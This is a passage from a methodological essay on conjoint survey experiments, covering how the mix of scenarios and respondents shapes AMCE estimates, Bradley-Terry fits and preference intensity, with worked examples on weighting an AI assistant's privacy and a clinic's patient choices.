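The new congressional figures are less certain than they look, because they come from simulations rather than a second survey with realistic candidates. De la Cuesta and colleagues fitted a model to the original answers and simulated surveys from it. The 95% interval around +5.69, from 4.13 to 7.25, shows how precise a new survey would be if the model were correct. When they estimated the effects directly from the original answers, for both offices together, they got −2.87 for the Republican distribution and +2.84 for the Democratic one, but both intervals included zero. The evidence that the mix matters is good, but the size of each party's effect is much less certain.

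### Matching the survey to the target

De la Cuesta and colleagues found that fewer than 4% of the articles they reviewed gave a theoretical reason in the main text for the distribution of profiles they used. They propose three ways to build the target distribution into the survey and one way to adjust for it afterwards.

| Method | Drawing rule | Data needed | Extra assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
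| Joint randomisation | Whole profiles at their target frequencies | Frequency of every combination | None |
| Marginal randomisation | Each attribute separately, at its own target frequencies | Frequency of each level | No interactions among three or more attributes |
| Mixed randomisation | Main attribute uniformly, all others at their target frequencies | Frequency of every combination of the other attributes | None |
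| Reweighting afterwards | Any distribution that covers the target | Frequency of each level | No interactions among three or more attributes |

Joint randomisation is the simplest in principle but needs the most data, because the assistant's designers would have to know how often each combination of stakes, urgency, type of user and type of information occurs. Marginal randomisation needs only the overall share of each level, which is much easier to find. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019), in *Conjoint Survey Experiments*, weighted levels in a similar way in a survey about Democratic presidential candidates. To make the profiles resemble the likely field, they made straight candidates four times as common as gay ones, and candidates without military service four times as common as those from any one branch.

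Independent draws can underrepresent combinations of features. Suppose people turn against privacy only when a request is both high-stakes and urgent, and that 5% of real requests are both while the rest are neither. The correct average is still +17. But if the designers draw each feature separately at 5%, only 0.25% of the survey's requests will have both, and the survey's average will be +19.85. Designers who know how often the two features coincide can draw them as a pair and draw the rest independently.

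Mixed randomisation works well for a survey about one or two attributes. For example, if few real answers reveal personal details, the designers can still show protective and revealing answers equally often while keeping the requests realistic. It works less well for a designer who wants weights for every attribute, because the estimates become less precise as the number of main attributes grows.

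Reweighting lets an analyst use existing answers. The analyst fits a model with all two-way interactions and then averages the effects at the target frequencies. This makes the estimates less precise. A standard measure of the loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight on each answer. If 10,000 answers are split evenly between low and high stakes, and the target is 95% low, the weights are 1.9 and 0.1 and the effective sample size is about 5,500. With five independent features that are all this skewed, weighting each answer directly would leave the equivalent of about 500 answers. A model that assumes there are no higher-order interactions would leave about 2,000.

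Weighting cannot recover preferences about combinations that the survey never showed. Hainmueller and colleagues let the analyst choose any target distribution, provided the survey's own distribution includes every combination in it. If designers leave out emergencies because the questions seem too unpleasant, they can only extrapolate to emergencies from answers about other scenarios.

### Whether odd scenarios confuse people

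A common complaint about uniform draws is that they produce absurd combinations, which make respondents puzzled or careless. In *Odd Profiles in Conjoint Experimental Designs*, Bansak and Jenke (2025) tested this by tracking the eye movements of 147 people as they chose between political candidates and between immigrants. Each person judged 60 pairs on each topic. Some sets of pairs had no odd profiles, while others had unusual ones, such as a woman who worked in construction, or implausible ones, such as a doctor with no education beyond college.

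Odd combinations made very little difference. Increasing their number by one standard deviation changed overall attention to a profile by less than 0.04 standard deviations. The AMCEs were also similar for profiles with many odd combinations and profiles with few. The participants were mostly students, heavily Democratic, and in a laboratory. Bansak and Jenke argue that such people should have paid more attention than ordinary survey respondents and been more likely to react to odd combinations.

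This removes one reason to avoid uniform draws but does not solve the problem of averaging. A respondent can answer a question about a pro-choice Republican carefully, and the answer can still get too much weight in the average. Bansak and Jenke recommend using other criteria to decide whether to allow odd combinations, including how closely the draws should reflect a target population.

Bansak and Jenke also suggest that odd profiles had so little effect because respondents consider attributes one at a time and think little about how the attributes fit together. The researchers leave open whether people decide this way outside surveys. The congressional results suggest that this explanation is not entirely true, since there would otherwise be few interactions and the mix of scenarios would hardly matter. Even if it is only partly true, it should worry anyone who sets weights for an AI system,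 because respondents who consider privacy and stakes separately may show a weaker interaction than they would endorse after thinking about the two together.

### What a Bradley-Terry fit recovers when the model is wrong

Fitting a Bradley-Terry or logit model avoids this problem only if the model is correct, in which case its weights should not depend on the mix of scenarios. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that otherwise the usual fitting method finds the closest available model, with each kind of comparison counting in proportion to how often it occurs in the data. The closest model is the one with the smallest average Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly one set of probabilities approximates another.

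In the privacy example, a model with a single weight for privacy is wrong, because it implies that protective answers win equally often at low and high stakes. For pairs that differ only in privacy, the true shares are 70% and 10%. The best single share is their average, weighted by frequency:

- With equal numbers of each kind, the share is 40% and the logit weight is ln(0.40 / 0.60) = −0.41.
- With 95% low-stakes requests, the share is 67% and the logit weight is ln(0.67 / 0.33) = +0.71.

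The sign reverses just as it did for the AMCE.

Collecting more answers does not solve this. Pukdee and colleagues created two sets of artificial preferences, one that a Bradley-Terry model could reproduce and one that no such model could. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted scores approached the same target in both cases. But the average error in the predicted choice probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the set a model could reproduce and 6.6 for the other.

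Another option is to choose the weighting of comparisons explicitly. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) converts each pair's choice probability into log-odds and finds the closest Bradley-Terry scores, counting every pair equally however often it appears in the data. Counting the two kinds of request equally in the same way gives a privacy weight of −0.67, the average of 0.85 and −2.20, regardless of how many questions of each kind the designers asked. But equal counting is also a choice of distribution, and here it gives the privacy weight the opposite sign from the one that suits the assistant's actual requests.

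Pukdee and colleagues also examined real data for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They trained a simple reward model on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested all four models on UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests. The model trained on UltraFeedback ranked 82% of the test pairs correctly, while the models trained on two datasets that emphasise safety ranked 74% and 75% correctly. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this gap partly to a mismatch between the training and test comparisons. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the result is consistent with that explanation but doesn't establish it.

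### The case for uniform draws

Hainmueller and colleagues recommend uniform draws unless there is a strong substantive reason to use something else. They mainly worry that researchers who can choose the weights may, deliberately or not, choose ones that produce the result they want. For example, a company that wants its assistant to share more data could find a target distribution that justifies this, but a fixed convention makes such a choice harder to hide.

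They also point out that traditional survey experiments have the same problem. The researcher varies one or two things and holds everything else constant, so the result applies only to that background. The definition of an AMCE at least specifies which backgrounds it averages over.

Uniform draws also have practical advantages. Bansak and colleagues mention that they are simple. Uniform draws also provide more information about rare cases. If the assistant's designers collect 10,000 answers at real frequencies, only 500 will concern high-stakes requests, compared with 5,000 under uniform draws. The standard error of the high-stakes effect will then be about three times as large. Realistic draws also make it hard to separate the effects of attributes that usually go together. A survey that copied the 115th Congress would contain almost no pro-choice Republicans, so it would be hard to tell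 whether voters were responding to party or to abortion policy.

Equal probabilities are not neutral, however, because the weight they give each kind of request depends on how the designer divides requests into levels. Suppose the designer replaces "high stakes" with three levels, medical, legal and financial, and the privacy effect is −40 in each. Low-stakes requests now make up a quarter of the survey instead of half, and the uniform AMCE falls from −10 to −25, even though neither public opinion nor the requests the assistant handles have changed.

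These arguments support using uniform draws to collect answers more strongly than using them to summarise answers. De la Cuesta and colleagues prefer to draw the survey's scenarios from the target distribution because this gives more precise estimates, which is sound advice for a study with one settled target. But an AI system's users and tasks can change within months, so its designers have more reason to cover every important kind of case well and accept some loss of precision when they reweight.

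### Choosing a target for an AI system

The most obvious target is expected use, which designers can estimate from records of past requests. Matching it gives +17 in the privacy example and makes the system agree with respondents as often as a single weight allows. But these records describe how people used an earlier system. If that system handled emergencies badly, people may have stopped bringing emergencies to it, and a survey based on the records would show emergencies too rarely. The mix of requests can also change when a company sells the same model to hospitals.

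Expected use also treats every decision as equally important. A designer who disagrees can multiply the frequency of each kind of case by the cost of getting it wrong. Suppose a mistake in a high-stakes case is k times as bad as one in a low-stakes case. The weighted effect is then

(0.95 × 20 − 0.05k × 40) / (0.95 + 0.05k).

This is positive when k is below 9.5 and negative when k is above that. If a mistake about someone's safety is 20 times as bad as a mistake about a gift, the result is about −11, close to the uniform figure. We cannot get k from the survey, because respondents only chose between answers and did not say how much worse one kind of mistake would be than another.

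A third approach is to choose the distribution on principle. A public agency might give every group of users equal weight, reasoning that a system should not serve people worse because their group is small. De la Cuesta and colleagues allow target distributions that match no real population, provided there is a theoretical reason for them. The worry about convenient weights applies fully here, but designers can address much of it by publishing the target and their reasons before they see the estimates, and by reporting how the result changes under other targets.

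All three approaches assume that the system needs a single privacy weight for all cases. If it can recognise high stakes, the designers can use a positive weight for low-stakes requests and a negative one for high-stakes requests, and the proportion of each no longer matters. They still need a target mix of cases for any differences that the rule ignores. Even a precise average over the right mix can be a poor guide to a case that the system could have treated separately.

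### Attributes that nobody included

A designer can reweight only the attributes that were in the survey. If the questions don't mention stakes, respondents will imagine them, and the result will be an average over whatever they imagined. With the effects above, the AMCE of privacy would be −4 if respondents pictured low-stakes requests 60% of the time and +8 if they pictured them 80% of the time. The designer could not correct for this, because the data would not show which stakes respondents imagined.

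Respondents may also treat an attribute they can see as a clue to one they can't. Bansak and colleagues call this masking. For example, voters may use a candidate's position on one policy to guess positions the survey never mentioned. Similarly, people who see that an answer protects privacy might assume that the assistant is cautious in general. The weight for privacy would then partly reflect their views on caution.

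The measured effect of one attribute can depend strongly on how often the others are shown. In a 2017 survey, Peterson asked 1,059 people to choose between political candidates, always showing the candidates' party but varying how many other facts people saw. De la Cuesta and colleagues used the answers to estimate how much sharing a respondent's party raised a candidate's chance of being chosen. The effect was about 62 percentage points when each other attribute appeared 20% of the time, and about 38 points when each appeared 80% of the time. Most of the drop came from two attributes, the candidates' positions on abortion and on government spending. They infer that respondents had been using party mainly as a clue to those positions.

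Including every conceivable attribute may give people so much information that they stop weighing it and choose by shortcuts. Bansak and colleagues judge from earlier experiments that online respondents can probably handle more attributes than political scientists normally use. Their own survey used ten. They warn that the limit depends on who the respondents are and how they are surveyed.

The attributes most worth including are those likely to change the effect of the values under study. Some of these, such as whether a user is in danger, belong in the survey even though the finished system may not be able to detect them. If it can't, it cannot use a separate weight for each case, but the designers can set a single weight by averaging over a stated estimate of how often users are in danger, and change it if that estimate turns out to be wrong.

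## When the average effect and the majority disagree

An AMCE averages over people as well as scenarios, and averaging over people can mislead a designer even when the mix of scenarios is right. *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) proves that an AMCE can have the opposite sign from the majority's preference, even if every respondent answers rationally. Defenders of the AMCE accept the proof but dispute whether the majority's preference on a single attribute is the right quantity to measure.

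*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 14,239 people to choose between proposals for regulating AI. It compares how often they chose proposals with different levels of an attribute, such as safety or innovation, and treats the difference as the direction and size of their preferences. In a fully randomised survey, this difference is the AMCE. However, *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) warns that an AMCE is not a majority preference and can have the opposite sign. A larger sample makes the estimate of the AMCE more precise but does not make it a measure of what the majority prefers.

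### Most respondents prefer the older patient

*Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2023) defends the AMCE with an example of three groups of imaginary voters. Suppose the respondents in the appointment survey belong to three groups with the same rankings and shares.

- Age-first respondents (30%) choose the younger patient. If the patients are the same age, they look at benefit, and then favour the longer wait.
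- Long-wait respondents (40%) choose the patient who has waited longer. If that is a tie, they look at benefit, and then favour the older patient.
- Short-wait respondents (30%) choose the patient who has waited less, perhaps because they think a new complaint is more likely to be urgent. If that is a tie, they look at benefit, and then favour the older patient.

When two patients differ only in age, 70% of respondents choose the older one. The table shows each attribute's effect in each group, in percentage points, when every profile is equally likely.

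| Group | Share | A: younger | B: more likely to benefit | C: waited longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age-first | 30% | +50 | +25 | +12.5 |
| Long-wait | 40% | −12.5 | +25 | +50 |
| Short-wait | 30% | −12.5 | +25 | −50 |
| Everyone (AMCE) | 100% | +6.25 | +25 | +8.75 |

The AMCE of being younger is 0.3 × 50 − 0.7 × 12.5 = +6.25 points. It is positive because the 30% of respondents who put age first choose the younger patient whenever the patients' ages differ. The other 70% favor the older patient, but they use age only to break ties on both benefit and waiting time, which occur in a quarter of pairs.

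The other two columns can also mislead a designer. Benefit has by far the largest AMCE, although no group puts it first. Waiting time comes first for 70% of respondents, but its AMCE is small because the preferences of the long-wait and short-wait groups mostly cancel out. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) notes that researchers often take a precisely estimated AMCE near zero as proof that an attribute doesn't matter, when it shows only that the average effect is weak.

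### The AMCE counts places in a ranking

A profile's Borda score is the number of rivals it beats in one person's ranking. With eight profiles, the favourite scores 7 and the least favourite scores 0. If all Q profiles are equally likely, then

effect of A for one person = (mean Borda score of younger profiles − mean Borda score of older profiles) / Q

and the AMCE is the average of this figure over respondents. For age-first respondents, the younger patients fill the top four places and have a mean score of 5.5, while the older patients have a mean of 1.5. The difference is 4, and 4/8 is 50 points. For the other two groups, age is only a tie-breaker, so the effect is −1/8. Abramson and colleagues proved this link between the AMCE and Borda scores for attributes drawn uniformly and independently. The Borda rule, which ranks options by their total scores, is one voting rule among several.

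Let p be the share of people who prefer the younger patient, s₁ the average size of the age effect among them, and s₂ its average size among everyone else. Then

AMCE = p × s₁ − (1 − p) × s₂.

If s₁ and s₂ are equal, the AMCE always has the same sign as the majority's preference. It has the opposite sign when the ratio of the minority's effect size to the majority's is greater than the ratio of people in the majority to people in the minority. In the clinic, people who favour older patients outnumber the rest by 7 to 3, but the minority's effects are four times as large, so the AMCE has the opposite sign to the majority's preference.

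These effects compare age with the other attributes in the same person's ranking. They don't measure how much age-first respondents care about the appointment compared with other people, which is a different sense of intensity.

The same respondents can also produce either sign, depending on what else varies:

- If only age varies, everyone's effect is 50 points in one direction or the other, and the AMCE is 0.3 × 50 − 0.7 × 50 = −20.
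- If age and waiting time vary, the AMCE is −2.5.
- If all three attributes vary, it is +6.25.

Each added attribute gives the larger groups another reason to choose one patient over the other, so their preference about age decides fewer of their answers. How often each level appears also affects how many of their answers age decides. Suppose the clinic draws its two patients independently, and they match on both benefit and waiting time in a share t of pairs. The AMCE of being younger is then 15 − 35t points, which is negative when t is above 3/7 (about 43%). If nine patients in ten are likely to benefit and, independently, nine in ten have waited a long time, t is about 67% and the AMCE is −8.5. We therefore can't judge whether the AMCE combines people's views fairly without knowing which scenarios it averages over.

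### A reversal with five voters

Imai (2020), in *Discussion*, reproduces a smaller example from a draft of Abramson and colleagues' article. Five voters rank a male Republican, a female Republican, a male Democrat and a female Democrat. Three rank the candidates in that order. The other two put the female Democrat first, followed by the female Republican, the male Democrat and the male Republican.

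Three of the five voters therefore prefer a man to a woman of the same party. But those three care more about party than gender, while the two who prefer women care more about gender, so the AMCE for being male is negative. The draft gives it as −1/15, which leaves out contests between identical candidates. Including them, as the clinic's figures do, gives −1/20, or −5 points.

The table adds another quantity, the number of contests that each side would win if everyone voted on each possible pair.

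| | Clinic: younger against older | Five voters: men against women |
|---|---|---|
| People who prefer the first, all else equal | 30% | 60% |
| Head-to-head share of the first | 56.25% | 45% |
| AMCE of the first | +6.25 | −5 |
| Contests the first wins by majority vote | 10 of 16 | 3 of 4 |

In the five-voter example, most people prefer men and men win most contests, but the AMCE conflicts with both results. In the clinic example, most people prefer older patients, but younger patients would win most of the votes because another group votes with the age-first group whenever waiting times differ. If the younger patient has waited longer, the long-wait group votes for them, and if the younger patient has waited less, the short-wait group does. So "what the majority wants" can mean either what most people prefer on a single attribute or which outcomes win most votes, and the two can differ.

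### How little an AMCE implies about the majority

Abramson and colleagues give a method for bounding the share of people who prefer a given feature. We can derive simple bounds from the definitions above if the attribute has two levels and each respondent's preferred level is the same in every all-else-equal comparison.

If a person always prefers the younger of two otherwise identical patients, each younger profile must rank at least one place above its older counterpart, so the effect of age is at least 1/Q. The effect is largest when every younger profile ranks above every older one. The average gap is then Q/2 places, and the effect is 1/2. For someone who always prefers the older patient, the effect lies between −1/2 and −1/Q.

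If a share p prefers the younger patient, the AMCE can therefore be no higher than p/2 − (1 − p)/Q and no lower than p/Q − (1 − p)/2. Solving for p gives

(AMCE + 1/Q) / (1/2 + 1/Q) ≤ p ≤ (AMCE + 1/2) / (1/2 + 1/Q).

With eight profiles and the clinic's AMCE of 0.0625, p can be anything from 30% to 90%. The three groups above put p at the lower end. For p to be 90%, 90% of respondents would have to use youth only as a final tie-breaker, and the other 10% would have to always choose the older patient.

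Adding attributes makes the range wider. The table applies the formula to the same respondents in the three versions of the survey.

| Attributes that vary | Profiles | AMCE of being younger | Possible share preferring the younger patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 2 | −20 | exactly 30% |
| Age and waiting time | 4 | −2.5 | 30% to 63% |
| Age, waiting time and benefit | 8 | +6.25 | 30% to 90% |

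A positive AMCE guarantees that a majority prefers the feature only if it is above 1/4 − 1/(2Q), where Q is the number of possible profiles. This threshold is 18.75 points for eight profiles and close to 25 points for a survey with many attributes. The AMCE for benefit in the clinic is above the threshold, but many published effects would not be. For example, Ono and Burden's survey found a 2.42-point penalty for women running for president. If respondents' preferences were as consistent as the bounds assume, the share who preferred the man, all else equal, could have been anywhere from about 5% to 100%.

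The low figure would require an unusual electorate, in which 5% of people choose by gender alone and everyone else considers it last. A designer who knows something about how people rank the attributes can rule out such extremes, but can't learn this from the AMCE. The range also widens if some respondents favour younger patients in some cases and older patients in others, because these respondents' individual effects can be closer to zero than 1/Q.

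### The case for the average

Bansak and colleagues agree that a positive AMCE does not imply a majority. They compare it to the average effect of a drug that saves a few lives but gives many people mild, temporary side effects. Its average effect on long-term health can be positive even though most patients are slightly worse off, and this isn't considered a defect of averages. The comparison is right about the arithmetic, but the medical average uses a common scale of health, whereas the AMCE adds up positions in different people's rankings.

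Their first positive argument is that the AMCE has a clear meaning under any distribution of scenarios. They define a profile's expected Borda score as

Q × (chance that a randomly drawn rival ranks below the profile).

When all profiles are equally likely, this is the ordinary Borda score. Otherwise, beating a common rival counts for more than beating a rare one. For example, the long-wait respondents' favourite is an older patient who is likely to benefit and has waited a long time, followed by a younger patient with the same two advantages. The ordinary Borda scores of these profiles are 7 and 6. In a clinic where nine patients in ten are likely to benefit and nine in ten have waited a long time, their expected scores are about 4.8 and 1.5. The gap is larger because the second profile makes up about 40% of all rivals in that clinic, and only the first profile beats it.

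Bansak and colleagues prove that the AMCE is proportional to a difference in expected Borda scores if the survey draws the two profiles independently of each other, even when attributes within a profile are correlated. The proof does not cover the Moral Machine's published effects, because the website built each group to contrast with the other.

Bansak and colleagues also show that the AMCE measures something election researchers want to know, which is the average change in a candidate's expected vote share when one attribute changes. This holds for an election whose candidates and voters match those in the survey, whatever form voters' preferences take and however the electoral system turns votes into seats. For example, an AMCE of −0.02 for male candidates means that they would get, on average, two percentage points less of the vote than female candidates. Of the 82 articles on voting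 that Bansak and colleagues reviewed, 87% used vote shares or individual vote choices as a key outcome.

Humphreys (2025) points out in *Survey experiments* that changing one attribute in a description leaves the others the same, but changing it in reality may change them too. Suppose voters care only whether candidates are honest, and gaining power makes candidates less honest. A survey that lists both attributes will find no effect of power, even though giving a candidate power would lose that candidate votes. An AI developer has the same problem if training an assistant to be more cautious also makes it less helpful, because the survey's weight for caution describes a change that leaves helpfulness the same.

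### The handedness example

Bansak and colleagues argue that the share of people who prefer a level can be a poor guide to how much that level matters. Suppose every voter prefers a candidate who shares their dominant hand, all else equal. Most people are right-handed, so a very large majority would prefer right-handed candidates, perhaps a larger majority than for any policy. But real candidates differ in many ways, so handedness would almost never decide a vote.

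If candidates vary on ten two-level attributes, including handedness, there are 1,024 equally likely profiles. If 90% of voters are right-handed, and all voters favor candidates who share their handedness but only to break ties, the AMCE of being right-handed is (0.9 − 0.1) / 1,024, or less than a tenth of a percentage point. A designer who used the 90% as a weight would make handedness one of the most important attributes in the system.

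This is a good reason not to use majority shares as weights, but it does not help a designer with the opposite problem, because the AMCE and the majority preference have the same sign in this example. Their signs differ in the clinic, so a designer who knows only the AMCE will favour the wrong patient when the two patients differ only in age.

### Why conjoint data rarely reveal the share

Their last argument is that the share of people who prefer the younger patient is hard to estimate in practice, because an analyst must first classify each respondent. Bansak and colleagues count people as preferring a level if they choose profiles with that level over profiles with the rival level more than half the time. A typical survey has only a few relevant answers from each person, so many of these classifications will be wrong.

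In the clinic example, suppose each respondent sees five random pairs in which one patient is younger than the other. Age-first respondents choose the younger patient all five times, so the analyst classifies them correctly. The other respondents choose the younger patient in 37.5% of such pairs, because waiting time or benefit usually decides. But about 28% of them will choose the younger patient at least three times out of five by chance, so the analyst will conclude that 49% of respondents prefer younger patients, when the true figure is 30%. With 21 such pairs per person, the estimate would still be about 38%.

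Adding respondents would not reduce this error, because it depends on the number of answers per person. The AMCE does not have this problem, because analysts can estimate it from everyone's combined answers without first classifying anyone.

The chance of winning a majority vote is easier to estimate than the share, but harder than the AMCE. With eight two-level attributes, there are more than 16,000 possible contests between a man and a woman. A thousand respondents answering 20 questions each would give little more than one answer per contest. Bansak and colleagues therefore suggest modelling the results of the votes, and their simulations are some early evidence that this can work.

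They recommend measuring the share with a different kind of study, such as one that asks directly about the attribute. They also question whether researchers who ask for the share really want it, since the share doesn't reflect how the attribute compares with others.

### Counting only direct comparisons

Ganter proposes a different measure, the average component preference (ACP), to remove the compositional effects that come from the mix of rivals. It uses only pairs whose levels differ. For two levels, the ACP is the head-to-head share minus one half. If a level has several rivals, the ACP is a weighted average over them.

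In the earlier example with three waiting times, the AMCE of long against short was 20 or 7 points, depending on how the long and short waits each did against the medium one. The ACP is 10 points in both cases.

Abramson and colleagues later proposed a similar quantity, the average feature choice probability. *Conjoint experiments*, a guide to the marginaleffects statistics package, calculates it for the immigration experiment. When one applicant used an interpreter and the other spoke fluent English, respondents chose the first 36% of the time, 14 points below an even split. The AMCE in the same analysis was −17 points.

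These quantities are better than the AMCE for describing how people choose between two particular levels, but they don't solve the problem in the clinic. Age has only two levels there, so its ACP is 56.25% − 50% = +6.25 points, the same as its AMCE. Bansak and colleagues make this point in general terms. Like the AMCE, the ACP averages over people and over the other attributes, so it combines the direction of people's preferences with their strength.

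A designer who adopts the ACP to find out "what people prefer" might therefore get the opposite of what most of them prefer. Ganter defines preferences as average choice probabilities, and by that definition the clinic's respondents do prefer younger patients. Abramson and colleagues define a group's preference by how many people hold it.

### What the dispute turns on

Imai, who discussed drafts of both articles, concluded that the two sides agree about the mathematics and disagree only about which quantity is useful, which depends on the application. In the clinic, an attribute's effect on choices depends on the other attributes and on who is answering. Imai adds that without such dependence, the two sides would have nothing to argue about.

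The disagreement is partly about what political scientists want to know. Bansak and colleagues reviewed articles on voting, most of which studied vote shares. Ganter reviewed 61 conjoint survey articles and found that 52 were purely about preferences, while the other nine were also about election results. Both findings can be right, because many researchers study elections while asking why voters choose as they do.

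Bansak and colleagues have the better argument about elections, because parties nominate whole candidates and voters almost never choose between two who differ in only one respect. But Abramson and colleagues are right that researchers often mistakenly report a positive AMCE as evidence that most people prefer a feature. Bansak and colleagues also advise against this, and recommend describing the AMCE as a change in the chance that people choose a profile, or in its expected vote share.

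### Which quantity a designer needs

The right quantity for an AI system's designer to use depends on what information the system has and what it can change. The argument from vote shares does not necessarily apply, because the designer is not trying to predict an election.

Suppose the clinic's system can see only the patients' ages and must either always choose the younger patient or always choose the older one. If the survey's mix of patients matches the clinic's, always choosing the younger patient will agree with 56% of respondents' choices between patients of different ages, and always choosing the older one will agree with 44%. The AMCE has the right sign for this system, although 70% of respondents prefer older patients when all else is equal.

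Now suppose the system has data on all three attributes and uses the AMCEs as weights: 6.25 for being younger, 25 for benefit and 8.75 for a longer wait. Benefit decides whenever the patients differ on it, and waiting time decides when benefit is tied. Age matters only when both are tied, and the system then picks the younger patient, although 70% of respondents want the older one in those cases. The table shows how often several rules would make the same choice as a randomly chosen respondent when the patients' ages differ.

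| Rule | Agreement with respondents |
|---|---|
| AMCEs as weights | 55% |
| The same weights, but with −6.25 for being younger | 65% |
| Always choose the younger patient | 56% |
| Follow the majority on each pair | 71% |

With the AMCEs as weights, the system does slightly worse than one that uses only age. Reversing the sign of the smallest weight, which is the weight on age, improves agreement by ten percentage points. The AMCE of age is positive because of pairs in which the patients also differ in other ways, but the system uses age only when the patients are otherwise the same.

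No set of weights can match the majority's preference on every pair. Among patients who are likely to benefit, majorities prefer an older patient with a long wait (A) to a younger one with a long wait (B), B to a younger one with a short wait (C), and C to A. A score can't reproduce this cycle, so the designer also needs a rule for combining people's answers.

Unlike a clinic choosing between patients, an assistant that writes its own answers can often change one feature of an answer and leave the rest alone, for example by removing a person's name from a summary. Bansak and colleagues ignore all-else-equal preferences mainly because voters almost never face such comparisons in elections, but an assistant can face them many times a day. The share of people who prefer the name removed, all else equal, is then directly relevant, and a designer who relies on the AMCE could choose the opposite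 of what most people prefer.

That share is also easy to measure. When the goal is to describe people's views, Humphreys advises researchers to check whether they can simply ask. If the clinic shows 1,000 respondents two patients who differ only in age, it can estimate the share who prefer the younger one to within about three percentage points. Careless answers would bias the estimate but would rarely change which side has the majority. If 15% of answers were accidentally reversed, a true share of 30% would appear as 36%.

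The purpose of a question about age alone is obvious, so some respondents may give the answer they think sounds best. The clinic can make this less likely by placing one or two matched pairs, which differ only in age, among the ordinary random ones. The random pairs then show how people weigh age against benefit and waiting time, and the matched pairs show which age most of them favor.

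## Three meanings of preference intensity

Defenders of the AMCE say that it counts the intensity of people's preferences as well as their direction. But "intensity" can mean three different things:

- Relative importance is how much an attribute matters to a person compared with the other attributes in the survey.
- Consistency is how reliably a person gives the same answer to the same question.
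- Stakes are how much better or worse off a person would be under one outcome than another, on a scale that also applies to other people.

Suppose two people take a survey about an AI assistant whose answers either protect or reveal the user's home address, and are either detailed or brief. One respondent is hiding from a violent former partner, and the other dislikes junk mail. Both care more about privacy than about detail, so they rank the four kinds of answer in the same order. If neither makes mistakes, they will make the same choice in every task. The survey will show that each puts privacy first, but not that one has far more to lose if the address is revealed.

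If the person in hiding takes the survey on a phone while looking after a child, they will probably make more mistakes. In most analyses, they will then seem to care less about privacy than the person who dislikes junk mail.

| Meaning | What it compares | What forced choices show |
|---|---|---|
| Relative importance | One person's attributes with each other | The order of the attributes, and sometimes the ratios between their weights |
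| Consistency | One person's answers to the same question | How often the answer changes, which depends on how much the person cares as well as how careful they are |
| Stakes | One person's gain or loss with another's | Nothing, without a further assumption |

### The scale problem

The random disturbance in a logit model can be larger for some people than for others. If a person has weights w and a disturbance of size s, the chance of choosing option x over option x′ is

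1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = (w / s) · (x − x′).

The weights and the noise appear only as the ratio w / s. *Quantifying Theory in Politics* (2023) shows that a researcher who sees only the choices can't separate the size of the weights from the amount of noise. Researchers on discrete choice call this the scale problem. Analysts normally deal with it by setting s to 1, so the "weights" they report are really weights divided by noise.

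Suppose two people hold opposite views of equal strength about the assistant. One wants private, brief answers and the other wants revealing, detailed ones. Each pair of weights lists privacy first and detail second.

| | True weights | Noise | Estimated weights | Picks the preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier person | (2, −2) | 0.5 | (4, −4) | 98% |
| Noisier person | (−2, 2) | 2 | (−1, 1) | 73% |

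The last column applies to two answers that differ by one unit on one attribute. The steadier person seems to care four times as much as the other. Their choices would be the same if they were equally steady and one really did care four times as much. Whether one person is steadier or cares more matters when a designer merges the estimates, because the average is (1.5, −1.5) even though the two views cancel out.

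Asking the same question twice does not help distinguish the two explanations. The steadier person would repeat an answer about 96% of the time and the noisier person about 61%, but these rates also depend only on w / s, so they would be the same under either explanation.

The ratio between one person's weights is more robust because anything that multiplies all the weights equally cancels out, as Hess (2026) shows in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*. Hess's example is the value of travel time, which is the weight on minutes divided by the weight on cost. In the clinic, estimated weights of 2 for benefit and 1 for waiting time imply the same tradeoff as weights of 1 and 0.5.

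Comparing people by expressing everyone's weights in a common unit, such as money, removes the noise but does not measure stakes. Hess considers travellers who mind delays equally but are less bothered by costs as their income rises. If a one-minute delay has a weight of −0.1 for everyone, and a cost of one pound has a weight of −1 for a poorer traveller and −0.5 for a richer one, the poorer traveller will pay 10 pence to save a minute. The richer one will pay 20 pence because money matters less to them.

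Some researchers try to estimate consistency separately. *Comparing patients' and other stakeholders' preferences for outcomes of integrated care*, a survey in eight European countries, used a model with a scale parameter for each respondent. Researchers often interpret this parameter as consistency, but a high value could equally mean that the respondent cares more about every attribute.

The interpretation is safer when the noise varies for a reason unconnected with people's values. *Exploring the importance of controlling heteroskedasticity and heterogeneity in health valuation* looks for differences in noise between early and late tasks and between types of task, and treats them as differences in behaviour. If all of a group's estimated weights fall by 30% between the first tasks and the last, fatigue is a better explanation than a loss of interest in every attribute. But because this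 comparison only measures changes within the group, we can't use it to determine whether one person's large weights come from strong views or from less noisy answers.

*Estimating preferences for a dermatology consultation using Best-Worst Scaling* warns that modelling answers as equally noisy when they are not can produce very large biases.

### Does the AMCE respect those who care most?

One argument for using AMCEs as weights is that they reflect preference intensity, so using them respects the people who care most. This argument relies on several premises, some weaker than others.

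The AMCE reflects more than the direction of a preference. In the clinic, a respondent who puts age first has four times as much influence over the result for age as one who uses age only to break ties.

But this is relative importance, so people who have more influence over one attribute have less over others. Someone who cares desperately about who gets the appointment has no more influence overall than someone who hardly minds. For everyone in the clinic's three groups, the effects of the three attributes add up to 87.5 points, ignoring their signs, and no respondent's total can exceed 93.75.

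The argument also assumes that mistakes don't change how much influence people have. Suppose two people both put age first but favour different ages. One gives the wrong answer 5% of the time and the other 25%. The measured effects of age on their answers shrink from 50 and −50 to 45 and −25, so the average is +10, although their views are exactly opposed. People who care more may take more care over their answers, which would make consistency partly a sign of stakes, but consistency also depends on how well people read, how tired they are and whether they have used such a survey before.

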